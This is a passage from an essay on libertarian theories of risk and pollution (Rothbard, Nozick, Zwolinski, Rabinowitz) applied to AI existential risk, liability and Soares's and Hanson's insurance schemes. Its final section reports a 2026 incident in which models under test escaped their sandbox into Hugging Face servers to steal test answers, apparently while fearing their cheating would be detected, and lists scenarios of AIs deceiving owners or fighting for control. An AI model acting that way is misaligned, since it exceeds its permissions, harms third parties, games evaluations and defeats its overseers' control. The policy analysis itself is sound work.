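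Block and Block meet a similar difficulty when they imagine a bomb whose trigger is a mile away from the rest of it, then ten feet, then an inch. They see no exact point at which the law may intervene, so they rely on context and the opinion of a "reasonable man". Rothbard had called that standard vague and subjective when courts used it to excuse defendants.

Infectious disease has also divided the strict school. A person who may be carrying a virus has attacked nobody, but can still infect a stranger by standing near him. Block later wrote in favour of lockdowns during the Covid pandemic, while Kinsella (2024), in *A Tour Through Walter Block's Oeuvre*, sides with Hans-Hermann Hoppe, another prominent follower of Rothbard, against him.

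### Zwolinski's dilemma

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), Matt Zwolinski argues that the principle has absurd implications for everyday risks if taken literally, and doesn't settle which risks to allow if relaxed. If every unwanted particle is an aggression, the law must forbid driving, wood fires and smoking as well as factories. In *Libertarianism and Pollution* he borrows an example from the economist David Friedman. If a neighbour has an absolute right to keep photons off his land, shining a flashlight at his house violates that right just as firing a thousand-megawatt laser at it does. In the IEA's *Libertarianism and pollution* (2015), Zwolinski adds that a consistent libertarian could not exhale.

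Mack exempts trivial intrusions, but that doesn't settle how serious an intrusion must be before the principle forbids it. Zwolinski thinks the principle is no more help with risk. Most people would ask how likely and how serious the harm is, what the activity is worth, and what a safer way of doing it would cost. The strict principle gives these considerations no weight, so it must either permit all risks or forbid them all.

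Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, tests the theory on a pollutant that comes from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories and makes people's skin itch once a year. If a person's right not to itch is as strong as his right to keep a spare kidney, most of the economy would have to close, and people would have very little liberty left.

The philosopher David Gordon gives one of the strict school's replies in Mises Wire's *Zwolinski on the NAP*. He says that Rothbard left the limits of harm to convention, meaning a society's prevailing understanding, and that risk can be handled the same way. Convention would allow flashlights and forbid lasers. But Sobel had already noted that convention also treats taxes as legitimate. A libertarian who accepts his society's view of smoke needs a reason to reject its view of taxation, and Gordon does not give one.

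George H. Smith (2013), in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, separates threats from accidents. Pointing a revolver at someone's head is a threat however many bullets it holds, so the victim need not wait for the shot. A plane crash is an accident, and Smith tells anyone who fears one to "move to a safer location". He concedes that pollution is a credible objection, but compares it to an unsolved problem in a science, which is no reason to abandon a theory until someone offers a better one. Smith has a point, because Zwolinski has no threshold of his own. Zwolinski's later paper, *Libertarianism and Pollution* (2014), finds that Nozick, Rothbard and Mack all fail to solve the problem fully but share the goal of "live and let live". That goal does not settle disputes over smoke, because the neighbours involved already disagree about what it requires.

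The philosopher J. C. Lester argues in *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* that both sides have overlooked how a prohibition also imposes on people. If I light a fire, you breathe my smoke, but if you stop me by force, I go cold and cannot cook. Either way, one of us imposes on the other, so nobody can obey an absolute ban on imposing. Lester concludes that libertarians should minimise impositions overall, with compensation where it makes sense. In *A response to "Libertarianism and pollution"* he applies this to cars. Exhaust imposes very little on each person, and most of those people also drive or receive deliveries, whereas a ban on driving would impose a great deal on nearly everyone.

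Lester's treatment of risk is further from Rothbard's. In *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, he writes that "Imposed risks are aggressions; actual damage is not necessary." He measures the size of the aggression roughly by what the victim would have to be paid to accept the risk. Someone might accept the risk from planes overhead for a few cents a year, but most people would want an enormous sum to face a revolver with one loaded chamber.

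Rothbard could not have accepted this, because he denied that anyone can add up different people's costs. A strict defender of property would also say that my right to a fire never included a right to fill your lungs with smoke, so you impose nothing on me by stopping me. Lester replies that we must work out what liberty is before we can say who owns what, and insists that he is describing liberty rather than defending a morality of consequences. But a judge who followed him would have to weigh one person's loss against another's, much as the river authority did with the chemical plant. Lester therefore escapes the dilemma by giving up the clear rule that made the strict view attractive.

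### What the tests mean for AI

Suppose a company is training an AI system that might escape human control and kill everyone. Rothbard's tests give the neighbours little basis for stopping it by force. The engineers have not attacked anybody and do not mean to. Rothbard quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett's rule that people may use force only against an act that is "something more than mere preparation" and that aims at a crime. The danger is in the future, experts disagree about it, and nobody can prove it beyond reasonable doubt in advance. A libertarian who applies these tests without exception will conclude that creating an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) violates nobody's rights until the AI begins to do harm.

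Block and Block's exemption leads to the same conclusion, since an AI laboratory looks more like a virus laboratory than a bomb. Rothbard holds drivers, not car manufacturers, liable for exhaust, and this rule would probably protect a developer whose customers misuse its model. His remedy for real injuries is a lawsuit by the victim or the victim's heirs, but human extinction would leave nobody to bring one. People also couldn't follow Smith's advice to move somewhere safer.

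The strict school's writings on weapons support the opposite conclusion. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would kill everyone wherever it was built, its harm can't be confined, and it resembles the doomsday bomb. Block and Block considered an art collector who wants to keep a live hydrogen bomb in his city basement purely to contemplate it. They thought the neighbours' view of the bomb should count for more than the owner's, provided that it was reasonable. Superintelligence's makers would say that they are building a useful product and not a weapon, but by the same test other people's reasonable view that it is a weapon would count for more. Whether that view is reasonable depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to kill people, which is the kind of judgement Rothbard wanted to keep out of the law.

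A strict libertarian who would ban a finished superintelligence might still reject Yudkowsky's plan to gather advanced chips under international supervision. Block and Block thought it absurd to outlaw stocks of copper, zinc and uranium just because someone could make a bomb from them, and AI chips, like those metals, have many peaceful uses.

Critics think a theory is flawed if it gives grounds to object to soot on a lawn but not to a gamble with every human life. Nate Soares, in *Apocalypse Insurance and the Hardline Libertarian Take on AI*, tries to fix this problem on libertarian terms. He argues that a staunch libertarian could charge even airlines a small sum for the risk of flying over people's houses, and could make AI developers pay in advance for the risks they create. Block and Smith, by contrast, would not charge the airlines.

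Zwolinski asked whether it would be wrong to scratch someone's finger if that would save the world. Lester answered that the principle is meant for the real world, so far-fetched cases don't refute it. But people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe think the danger is real, so whether Lester's answer works depends on the evidence about AI.

Rothbard's followers can still make the serious reply that the larger an imagined disaster is, the more force it seems to justify, even when the evidence for it is thin. Extinction is therefore an ideal excuse for a tyrant. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before acting on a warning, but a much weaker reason to forbid acting on evidence about the future, however strong it is.

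### When nobody attacks anyone

AI could also ruin people without breaking any rule that Rothbard recognised. Suppose AIs gradually become better and cheaper than people at every job, and the businesses that run on them outbid everyone else for land and energy. Nobody steals anything or threatens anyone, but most people end up with no way to earn a living.

Rothbard's 1982 paper includes a small version of this case, in which a razor blade seller loses business to a rival with a better blade. Like the old baker, the seller has no claim, and the same reasoning applies if every worker in the world loses out at once. If the workers forced the owners of the AIs to stop or to share their profits, Rothbard would have to call the workers the aggressors. He would let them organise a boycott, since he thought people may boycott for any reason, but a boycott achieves little against businesses that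 no longer need them as customers.

In *Why We Shouldn't Be Concerned About AI Replacing Jobs*, Block (2025) describes technological unemployment as the way people become better off. The usual argument is that when a machine replaces workers, they go on to produce something else. That has often been true, but it depends on people still being able to do something more cheaply than a machine, and in this case they can't.

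People could still live off what they own. Someone with land could rent it to the AI businesses, and someone with shares in those businesses would grow rich. This doesn't help people who have only their labour to sell, and the owners might not stay owners for long. Rothbard's law would protect them from fraud, but not from a very persuasive AI that talks them into a bad sale without saying anything false. His rule that unused resources belong to whoever first uses them would also favour the owners of the fastest machines, who could claim the seabed or the asteroids before anyone else arrived. Giving every living person a share of all unclaimed resources now, and letting people trade from there, could avoid this. But Rothbard could not accept that, because it would make people owners of things they have never used.

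Mill too gave the losers of a fair competition no claim, but only because he believed open competition served the general interest. If competition with machines left most people with nothing, he could have concluded on the same principle that the displaced workers did have a claim.

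## Nozick's view that risky acts may be banned if those banned are compensated

Rothbard would let people use force only against someone who has begun an attack. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, started from similar natural rights but thought people may sometimes stop a dangerous act before it hurts anyone, provided they compensate the person they stop for the losses the ban causes. He needed this conclusion for his defence of the state. In a society with only private protection agencies, some people would insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves, perhaps judging guilt by a method as unreliable as reading tea leaves. The largest agency would want to protect its customers from them, and Nozick had to show that it could do so without violating the rights of people who had never signed up.

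### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area in "moral space". Hitting someone, taking his bicycle or dumping soot on his roof without his consent crosses the line. Nozick asks whether others may cross it if they compensate him afterwards, although most people assume that a right rules such acts out.

Nozick uses "payment" to mean full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off, in the victim's own view, than if the other person had never acted. He assumes that the victim takes reasonable steps to limit the loss. Suppose a lorry driver knocks down a farmer's fence, and mending it at once would cost $200. If the farmer leaves the gap open and loses $2,000 worth of sheep, the driver owes only $200, because a sensible farmer would have lost only that much.

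One reason to punish people as well as making them pay is that many of them get away. Let p be the chance of capture and G the offender's gain. If he is unlucky, he bears three costs: compensation beyond the return of whatever is left of the loot (C), the ordeal of arrest and trial (D), and the expense of the investigation (E). Compensation alone will probably fail to deter him if

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

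A thief who would gain $100 and has a one-in-five chance of being caught has an expected gain of $80. Being caught would have to cost him $400 to cancel that gain, so a society that wants to deter him may need to impose a penalty on top of compensation.

This doesn't explain what is wrong with taking things openly and paying on the spot. Nozick objects that the taker keeps all the gains from the exchange. Suppose a boat owner would accept $300 for a day's use of her boat, and a visitor would pay up to $1,000. If they bargained, they would settle on a price in between and share the $700 difference. If he takes the boat and leaves $300, she is fully compensated, but he keeps the whole $700. Nozick had no theory of the right split, but he saw no reason why it should always favour the taker. Letting the two negotiate is the best way to find out what price they would have agreed on.

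His more original objection concerns fear. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court may think the neighbour came out ahead. But if a stranger tells him that he may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. The stranger could compensate his victims for their fear, but nobody would compensate the people who feared an attack that never came. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in banning assault. It has less reason to ban borrowing cars without permission, if the borrower is certain to pay for all the inconvenience, because that prospect doesn't frighten people.

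Nozick found it puzzling that people fear an injury even when the payment would more than make up for it. He concluded that they fear parts of the package, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole. He conceded that if people who grew up among random assaults would get used to them, fear would not be a very deep reason for banning assault. He partly answered Rothbard's warning that fear could justify almost any amount of force by counting fear only when the feared act would itself cross someone's boundary. Neighbours who dread an unfamiliar religion therefore have no grounds for banning it.

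In his 1977 article *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, the philosopher Joshua Rabinowitz doubted that these reasons explain what libertarians believe about consent. He imagines that John's daughter is drowning and that Sam, a fisherman, has a rope he will rent for $4,000. Rabinowitz takes for granted that a libertarian must say John may not take the rope against Sam's will, even if he pays for the wear. But John can easily afford full compensation for the use of a cheap rope, and a price extracted from a desperate father is not obviously fair. Few people would live in fear of a rule that let others borrow a rope to save a life. If John still does wrong, it is probably because Sam has not consented, and in that case it is hard to see why any boundary crossing without consent should be lawful.

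### Why he would not ban every crossing

Nozick rejected a total ban on crossing people's boundaries without their consent because careful people would then live under a constant threat of punishment for accidents. Even someone who crosses a boundary deliberately may have had no way to ask first. For example, the owner may be halfway through six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or the act may be sure to affect somebody, but only a huge survey could find out whom. If the survey would use up the whole national income of the United States, he thought it didn't matter whether asking was called impossible or merely very expensive. In either case, a ban would lose the benefits of acts that could pay for all the damage they do.

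Nozick therefore allowed people to cross some boundaries without prior agreement and compensate the victims afterwards, if the act doesn't spread fear and reaching agreement first would cost too much. He rejected as too lax the test an economist might use, that agreement costs too much whenever it is even slightly more expensive than compensating afterwards, because a trivial saving doesn't justify using people without their permission. Allowing only acts whose benefits are "great enough" is of little help without a way to decide which those are, and he admitted that he had not found a precise rule.

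### Why no probability marks the line

Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. A single cut-off, such as one in a thousand, would treat a risk of a bruise the same as an equal risk of death. It seems more sensible to forbid any act whose expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed value.

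However, natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the fixed value is the smallest harm that counts as a violation, it can't be more than a penny. Suppose a motorist has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100,000 worth of harm to a particular pedestrian. The expected harm is ten cents, ten times that of the theft, so the motorist may not drive. Raising the value enough to permit driving would also permit petty theft. The theorist could use one rule for harms that are certain and another for risks, but he would then need a separate reason for where he draws the line for risks.

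Nozick suspected that it might be a mistake to look for a cutoff on a continuous scale of probability, since any point between zero and one will seem arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and could then forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory like this. Block and Block later attempted one by testing whether a weapon's owner can confine its harm to an attacker.

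Nozick considered three policies for any risky act. Society can ban it, allow it if the person pays those he hurts, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers, whether or not he hurts them. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested that people would agree to do without most of these payments. Each would accept ordinary dangers from other people's driving in return for the right to drive. Nozick thought paying for every risk would be fairer but enormously cumbersome. He also noted that Fried's bargain leaves out a child who dies in traffic, because the child has borne the risks without ever getting to impose any.

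### Paying the epileptic who may not drive

Compensation after an accident is worth little if the person at fault has no money and no insurance. But a law that kept all such people from doing anything risky would restrict many who will never hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without an accident, but nobody can tell in advance which epileptics will be harmless. Nozick asks why the epileptic should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. In a society that depends on cars, someone banned from driving will have to pay for taxis or a chauffeur, so Nozick argues that those who are safer because of the ban should compensate him.

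Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people may forbid an act that only might harm them, but they must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage. Nozick did not want the principle to cover everyone whom a ban stops. In his view, a man who plays Russian roulette on strangers should get nothing when they stop him, and neither should a manufacturer whose neighbours forbid an efficient but very dangerous process.

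It is harder to say what distinguishes these cases. Nozick first pointed out that almost everybody drives, while few people play Russian roulette on strangers. But one could also describe the roulette player as having fun and the manufacturer as earning a living, and almost everybody does those things too. So Nozick compared each person's situation under the ban with the normal one. The epileptic can no longer get around as other people do. The manufacturer has lost his most profitable method, but if he has other ways to make money, he is no worse off than most people. Nozick thought he should perhaps receive some compensation if the dangerous process were his only possible way to earn a living. He said the same of a man whose only possible enjoyment was playing Russian roulette on others with a 100,000-chamber gun.

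Having to pay compensation also discourages bans that aren't worth their cost. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each value their extra safety at $5 a year, and giving up driving costs the epileptic $3,000 a year in taxis. The ban is worth $5,000 a year to the neighbours, so they can compensate him and still come out ahead. If the taxis cost $8,000, they will not want to pay and he will go on driving, which Nozick thought was the right result.

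One might object that the neighbours either have a right to stop the epileptic, and owe him nothing, or have no such right, and should leave him alone. Nozick replied that they may have a right to stop him only if they pay him. But he had complained that the man who took the boat kept all the gains, and here the neighbours keep $2,000 of theirs. It is unclear why they shouldn't have to bargain with the epileptic.

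Nozick answers that the boat owner has something to offer, while a person who agrees not to endanger his neighbours leaves them no better off than if he had never existed. He called such exchanges unproductive and compared them to blackmail, which Rothbard thought should be legal because it involves no violence. For Nozick, an author who leaves a secret out of a book may charge for the royalties he loses, but not for everything the frightened subject would pay. Similarly, the epileptic may claim his $3,000 but may not hold out for $5,000.

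### Noise, soot and twenty-cent harms

In a short passage on pollution, Nozick sets aside the search for a boundary and argues that society should permit a polluting activity when its benefits exceed its costs, including the damage from the pollution. If a noisier kind of aircraft lowers the value of homes around an airport, it should fly only if it is worth more to the passengers than the neighbours lose. Those who benefit should actually pay for the damage. The airline might soundproof the houses and then cover any remaining loss of value.

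Ordinary lawsuits can achieve this when each victim loses a lot. But nobody goes to court over twenty cents, so someone who does that much harm to every American will face no lawsuit, even though the total in 1974 would have been more than $40 million. Nozick blamed the expense of enforcing property rights, not private property itself. He suggested that any law firm might sue on behalf of the whole public, pay a share to everyone who claimed one, and keep the rest. He offered this only to show that some such arrangement was possible.

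Nozick's scheme is more practical than Rothbard's demand that each victim prove who injured him, but it leaves judges a lot to decide. Nozick regretted that a rival proposal for tradable pollution permits required a central decision about the total amount of pollution, but under his own scheme, a court that sets a price on each ton of smoke also influences the total. He discussed only pollution's effects on property, in which he included people's lungs, and set aside the case of a factory that harms nobody but turns the sky grey-green.

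The philosopher Peter Railton raised an early form of Zwolinski's dilemma in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), a paper on natural property rights, pollution and risk. He argued that if believers in natural rights avoid banning nearly everything by letting polluters pay, they begin to weigh costs and benefits, which natural rights were supposed to prevent.

Mack's "elbow room" is meant to avoid this, because on his view a whiff of smoke or an ordinary traffic risk doesn't violate anyone's rights. Rights can then still protect people firmly against serious intrusions, but the person who breathes the smoke gets nothing, whereas Nozick would have looked for a way to compensate him.

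### Judging risks one at a time

Nozick knew that many acts, each too low in risk to frighten anyone, can add up to a serious danger. Running a railway may expose a passer-by to as much risk as a game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, and a society might reasonably allow the railway and ban the game. But he thought that no one in a world without government would have the right to make that choice for everybody, because a group has only the rights its members have as individuals. People who agree to limit their own risky acts therefore can't impose the limit on a neighbour who refuses.

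Rabinowitz considers this the basic mistake and traces it to two assumptions. The first is that a government may use force only where a single person could have used it. The second is that nobody may stop an act unless it is serious enough by itself, regardless of what unconnected people are doing at the same time.

The doctoral thesis that followed, Rabinowitz's *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), shows where the second assumption leads. In its example, one man owns a group of factories whose combined danger frightens the people nearby, and they order him to reduce it or close. He sells each factory to a different buyer. The total danger is unchanged, but no single owner now creates enough of it for anyone to stop him. To use invented numbers, suppose that people may forbid anyone to impose a 1 percent yearly risk of serious illness, and that ten factories each add 0.3 percent.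 One owner of all ten would be far over the limit, but ten separate owners could carry on indefinitely. The neighbours could still claim for damage they could trace, but they couldn't reduce the total risk.

Rabinowitz wanted society to start from the fact that nearly everyone both creates risks and bears them. Public rules would set an acceptable total level of risk and divide up permission to create it, and he thought democratic procedures should probably decide who makes those rules. This is compatible with a small state, because the rules would only protect people from harm.

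Nozick argued against making people join schemes that benefit them. In his example, your neighbours run a public-address system and take turns giving up a day to entertain the street. You have enjoyed the music for 138 days when your turn comes. He argued that you don't have to take it, just as nobody may throw books into your house and demand payment for them.

Rabinowitz accepted this for entertainment but not for protection from harm. If you find a stranger unconscious in the road and hire an ambulance, it seems reasonable to ask him to repay you later, even though he never agreed to it. The comparison is imperfect because a factory owner, unlike the stranger, is able to answer. But when a rule protects everyone in the area whether or not they cooperate, each of them has a selfish reason to refuse. Rabinowitz conceded that forcing them to cooperate violates the libertarian ban on aggression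 as he had stated it.

His argument is probably the stronger one, at least for the harms that the three-tier rule assigns to governments. No single spray can thinned the ozone layer, so if officials had to judge each can separately, they could not have restricted any.

### Whether the rights are still rights

Other critics think that Nozick had already conceded too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the change in his view with a legal distinction. Under a property rule, nobody may use your things without your permission, while under a liability rule others may if they compensate you. In his chapter on risk, Nozick seems to treat rights as claims to compensation, which give a veto only where adequate payment is impossible or impractical. Later in the book, when he attacks the redistribution of income, he returns to the stronger property rule and does not suggest that compensation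 would excuse taking the results of someone's labour. If it did, a government that taxed people and returned services worth as much to them could claim to have wronged nobody.

Warren makes this view the centre of his case that Nozick failed to justify the state. Natural-rights theorists, he argues, usually hold that only consent makes it permissible to cross the boundaries set by a person's rights, apart from a few exceptions such as a looming catastrophe or a patient too ill to be asked. Nozick quietly added exceptions for acts that are merely risky. His protection agency may act against known dangers and also against procedures whose reliability it knows too little about. Warren thinks that small changes in how much risk or compensation one accepts then vastly change what a government may do. By 1989 Nozick was defending taxes for symbolic public purposes, which Warren regards as the natural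 result.

There are also objections to the compensation itself. Barnett, whom Warren quotes, argued that compensating a victim makes up for a wrong but does not make it permissible. No market can set the price, either, when one side has never agreed to sell. In Nozick's account of the state, the agency compensates people by offering them its protection, and those who refuse the offer still count as compensated.

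Mack told Warren that Barnett's complaint begs the question, because Nozick was arguing that a ban with compensation violates no right. This is a fair reply to Barnett, but it doesn't settle how much risk justifies a ban. Warren is right that Nozick left this open, and Nozick himself called his principle "somewhat fuzzy". Such rights still have value, because the epileptic can insist on his taxi fares, while a government that only compared total costs with total benefits could take away his licence and give him nothing. Warren draws the line at aggressive action, which leaves out the drunk driver, so he too needs some account of risk.

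Nozick's principle can be applied to AI, though he did not do so himself. In an early review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* for *Reason*, Mack asks what others may do about a machine on its owner's land that probably won't explode but might destroy the whole neighbourhood. Building a dangerous technology is like running that machine, and is closer to Nozick's example of a dangerous factory than to driving or Russian roulette. Unlike the roulette player, developers are trying to make something useful, but few people do such work and most who do could earn a good living in other ways. If the danger were serious enough to justify a ban, they would probably get no more compensation than the roulette player. A blind man who relied on the technology to read his letters would have a much better claim, because losing it would put him at a disadvantage like the epileptic's. The developers might answer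 that they are only writing software, as millions of people do, and Nozick never found a reliable way to decide which description of an activity should count.

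## Making developers pay for the risk through liability and insurance

Nozick never found a reliable test for which risky acts people may ban before anyone gets hurt. Many libertarians would rather avoid the question by letting people build what they like and making them pay for any damage. A company then has as much reason to avoid burning down its neighbour's warehouse as its own. Nobody needs an official's permission to start, and courts only have to judge harms that have already happened.

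Liability also requires less knowledge from officials than regulation does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes this Hayekian argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He points out that a regulator must know both how large a risk is and which precautions would reduce it. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so a regulator can't write the right rules. A developer that expects lawsuits has to look for the answer itself, and its engineers know the system better than any agency does.

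Most American injury cases depend on negligence, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That is hard to show for AI, because experts disagree about what reasonable care would be and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, which Rothbard favoured, the victim doesn't have to show it. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite, where debris may hit someone however careful the crew is. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. American lawmakers once treated aircraft this way, as the law professor Bryan Choi notes in DT Next's *Product liability*. Weil adds that strict liability gives a firm a reason to invent better precautions, whereas under a negligence rule it can stop once it has taken the usual ones.

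### When the damage is more than the firm owns

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they are unable to pay in full what a court orders. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does damage D. If the firm's assets are A, it will choose the x that minimises

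x + p(x) × min(D, A),

where min(D, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. As long as A is larger than D, the firm counts all the damage. Otherwise it ignores everything above A.

Suppose a precaution costs $60 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It saves society an expected $5 billion. But a firm with assets of $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it saves only 0.5 percent of $10 billion, or $50 million, and will not buy the precaution.

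Firms can also make themselves judgment proof on purpose. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2005) analyse an entrepreneur who borrows from lenders with first claim on the company's assets. If an accident bankrupts the company, the lenders are paid before the victims.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly, but less careful if insurers can't, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Compulsory insurance may also shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

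Insurance coverage is also limited. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that policies now tend to cover at most around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

After an extinction there would be no victims to sue, no court and no insurer. Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, remarks of one well-known scenario that the casualty insurance industry perishes along with humanity. People might try to sue beforehand, but lawyers are wary of that idea, according to Kang (2026), in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

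### Bargaining with eight billion people

People who can't collect damages after a harm might instead agree on a price beforehand. The economist Ronald Coase examined such bargains in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Suppose one more steer earns the rancher $50 and destroys $30 worth of corn. If the farmer has a right to undamaged crops, the rancher can pay him between $30 and $50 and keep the steer. If the rancher has a right to let his cattle roam, he also keeps the steer, because the farmer won't pay $50 to prevent $30 of damage. The law therefore determines only who bears the loss. Coase showed that this holds whenever bargaining costs nothing, but he stressed that real bargaining is often too expensive to happen.

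A developer whose AI might kill everyone would have to bargain with about eight billion people. If reaching each person and recording an answer cost $5, the developer would spend $40 billion before paying anyone for the risk. Refusals would be a much bigger obstacle. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of saying no, the probability that all eight billion would say yes would be about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. Many of these people are also small children, who can't consent.

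Giving the right to the developer instead would not help. The public would have to pay the developer to stop, and each person would have a reason to leave the payment to others. Even if the public raised the money, another company could announce a similar project and ask for the same sum. Nozick would have called this an unproductive exchange, since the public would get nothing for its money except being left alone.

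### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2023 that developers should pay everyone in advance for the danger. He begins with ordinary insurance. Suppose 100 people each own $1 million, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 million worth of damage. None of them could pay for that alone, but if each puts in $100,000, the pool holds $10 million, which is the total damage they should expect to cause. Someone who takes such a risk without insurance keeps any profit but leaves strangers with any loss. Soares regards this as an indirect form of theft, and thinks that whoever enforces the rules against stealing should also prohibit this.

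Ordinary liability cover would be very cheap for a company that might kill everybody, because if it did, nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants the company to directly pay each person it endangers, as the price of taking the risk. The price would rise with the danger, so a reckless company could not afford to continue. He suggests using large prediction markets to estimate the risk. In his ideal, nobody would use violence to collect the money, and civilised people would stop trading with companies that refused to pay.

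Soares nevertheless advocates a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states. He doubts that humanity could organise anything as intricate as apocalypse insurance, whereas states already exist and have cooperated over nuclear weapons. He does not expect the shutdown to succeed, and he would prefer a solution without government force. He spent years on technical research partly because he had little faith in governments, and turned to them as a last resort when the research made too little progress.

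The insurance scheme therefore mainly shows that libertarians can object to the risk without giving up any of their principles. Strict libertarians would dispute that, since Rothbard held that there is no theft until somebody takes something. But anyone who accepts strict liability already thinks people should pay for accidental damage, and it would be odd to excuse only those whose accidents are too large to pay for. A familiar gap remains, because Soares accepts that some risks are too small to be worth billing for but doesn't say how small.

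### A premium of $100 billion a year

A commenter under Soares's essay tried to work out the premium. He took a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, an estimate from superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), and valued the world at 20 times its annual output. World output was then about $105 trillion, so the world was worth $2,100 trillion and the expected loss was about $8 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, this comes to

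0.0038 × $2,100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $104 billion a year,

or about $100 billion in round numbers. Each of eight billion people would receive about $13 a year.

The premium depends heavily on the assumptions. Valuing the world by its output makes each life worth about $260,000, and the commenter called his figure a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. At $10 million per life, the premium would be about $4 trillion a year. With the original valuation but a risk of 10 percent, which Soares says most people working on the problem would consider the minimum, it would be $2.7 trillion. Equal payments are also appropriate only if the risk is spread evenly over the 77 years. If nearly all of it falls in the first ten, developers should pay about $800 billion in each of those years, since people who die in the tenth year can't collect the remaining 67 payments.

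A contract needs a single probability, but people disagree about what it should be because there are no past apocalypses from which to calculate a rate, and personal judgements differ. On the commenter's figures, even a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world costs about $1 million a year, and few laboratories could prove that their risk was lower. Another commenter, who sympathised with libertarianism, feared that whoever set the probability could use it to punish activities that had harmed nobody.

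Some people would not accept the risk at any price. One participant in the discussion said he would take a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Because the scheme pays everyone at once, a single rich person could block it. A government could set the price and impose it on those who refuse, but that would apply Nozick's rule that people may cross a boundary if they pay, and the payment would no longer be evidence of consent.

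Soares suggests that developers could pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology creates, although he cautions that the future is not quite theirs to give away and that perhaps they should borrow against their own share of it. The commenter who calculated the premium saw a large loophole in this. OpenAI could announce that if it builds superintelligence it will keep 9 percent of the universe instead of 10, and count the difference as its premium. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the promise would make nobody safer. If developers have to pay in today's money, however, the scheme might forbid a project with a 0.38 percent chance of disaster and a 99 percent chance of a wonderful future, even though many people would want it to go ahead. Soares agreed that his proposal was underspecified.

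### Extra damages for smaller accidents

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried than Soares about an imminent catastrophe. He wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is large and cost little if it is small. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, deals with "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks that for each scenario this extreme there are probably many in which the AI tries something similar and fails. Heavy damages for the failures would give owners a reason to prevent the successes. He would make liability strict, require insurance, and set the damages D by a formula:

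D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N is the number of these eight conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
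- it stole property from someone other than its owners

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2 and an accident does $9 million in harm. If none of the conditions contributed, the owner owes $10 million. With three of them the owner owes $80 million, and with all eight, $2.56 billion. Raising F from 2 to 3 would increase that last figure to about $66 billion. Because of M, even a minor accident is expensive if it resembles the extreme scenario. An accident that did only $10,000 in damage but met all eight conditions would cost the owner about $259 million.

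Hanson wanted a formula so that judges and juries would have little discretion. Weil told Filan that they would still have plenty, because many of the formula's conditions are matters of degree. He also said he saw no good reason to weight the conditions equally.

An incident in July 2026 supports Weil's criticism. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards when the models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks, and took someone else's property, so N is at least 3. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. That delay might count as negligent monitoring, and breaking out of the test environment might count as fighting for control. One account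 in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) describes the agents as fearing that someone would detect their cheating, which suggests deception. N could therefore be anything from 3 to 6, so with F at 2 the multiplier could range from 8 to 64.

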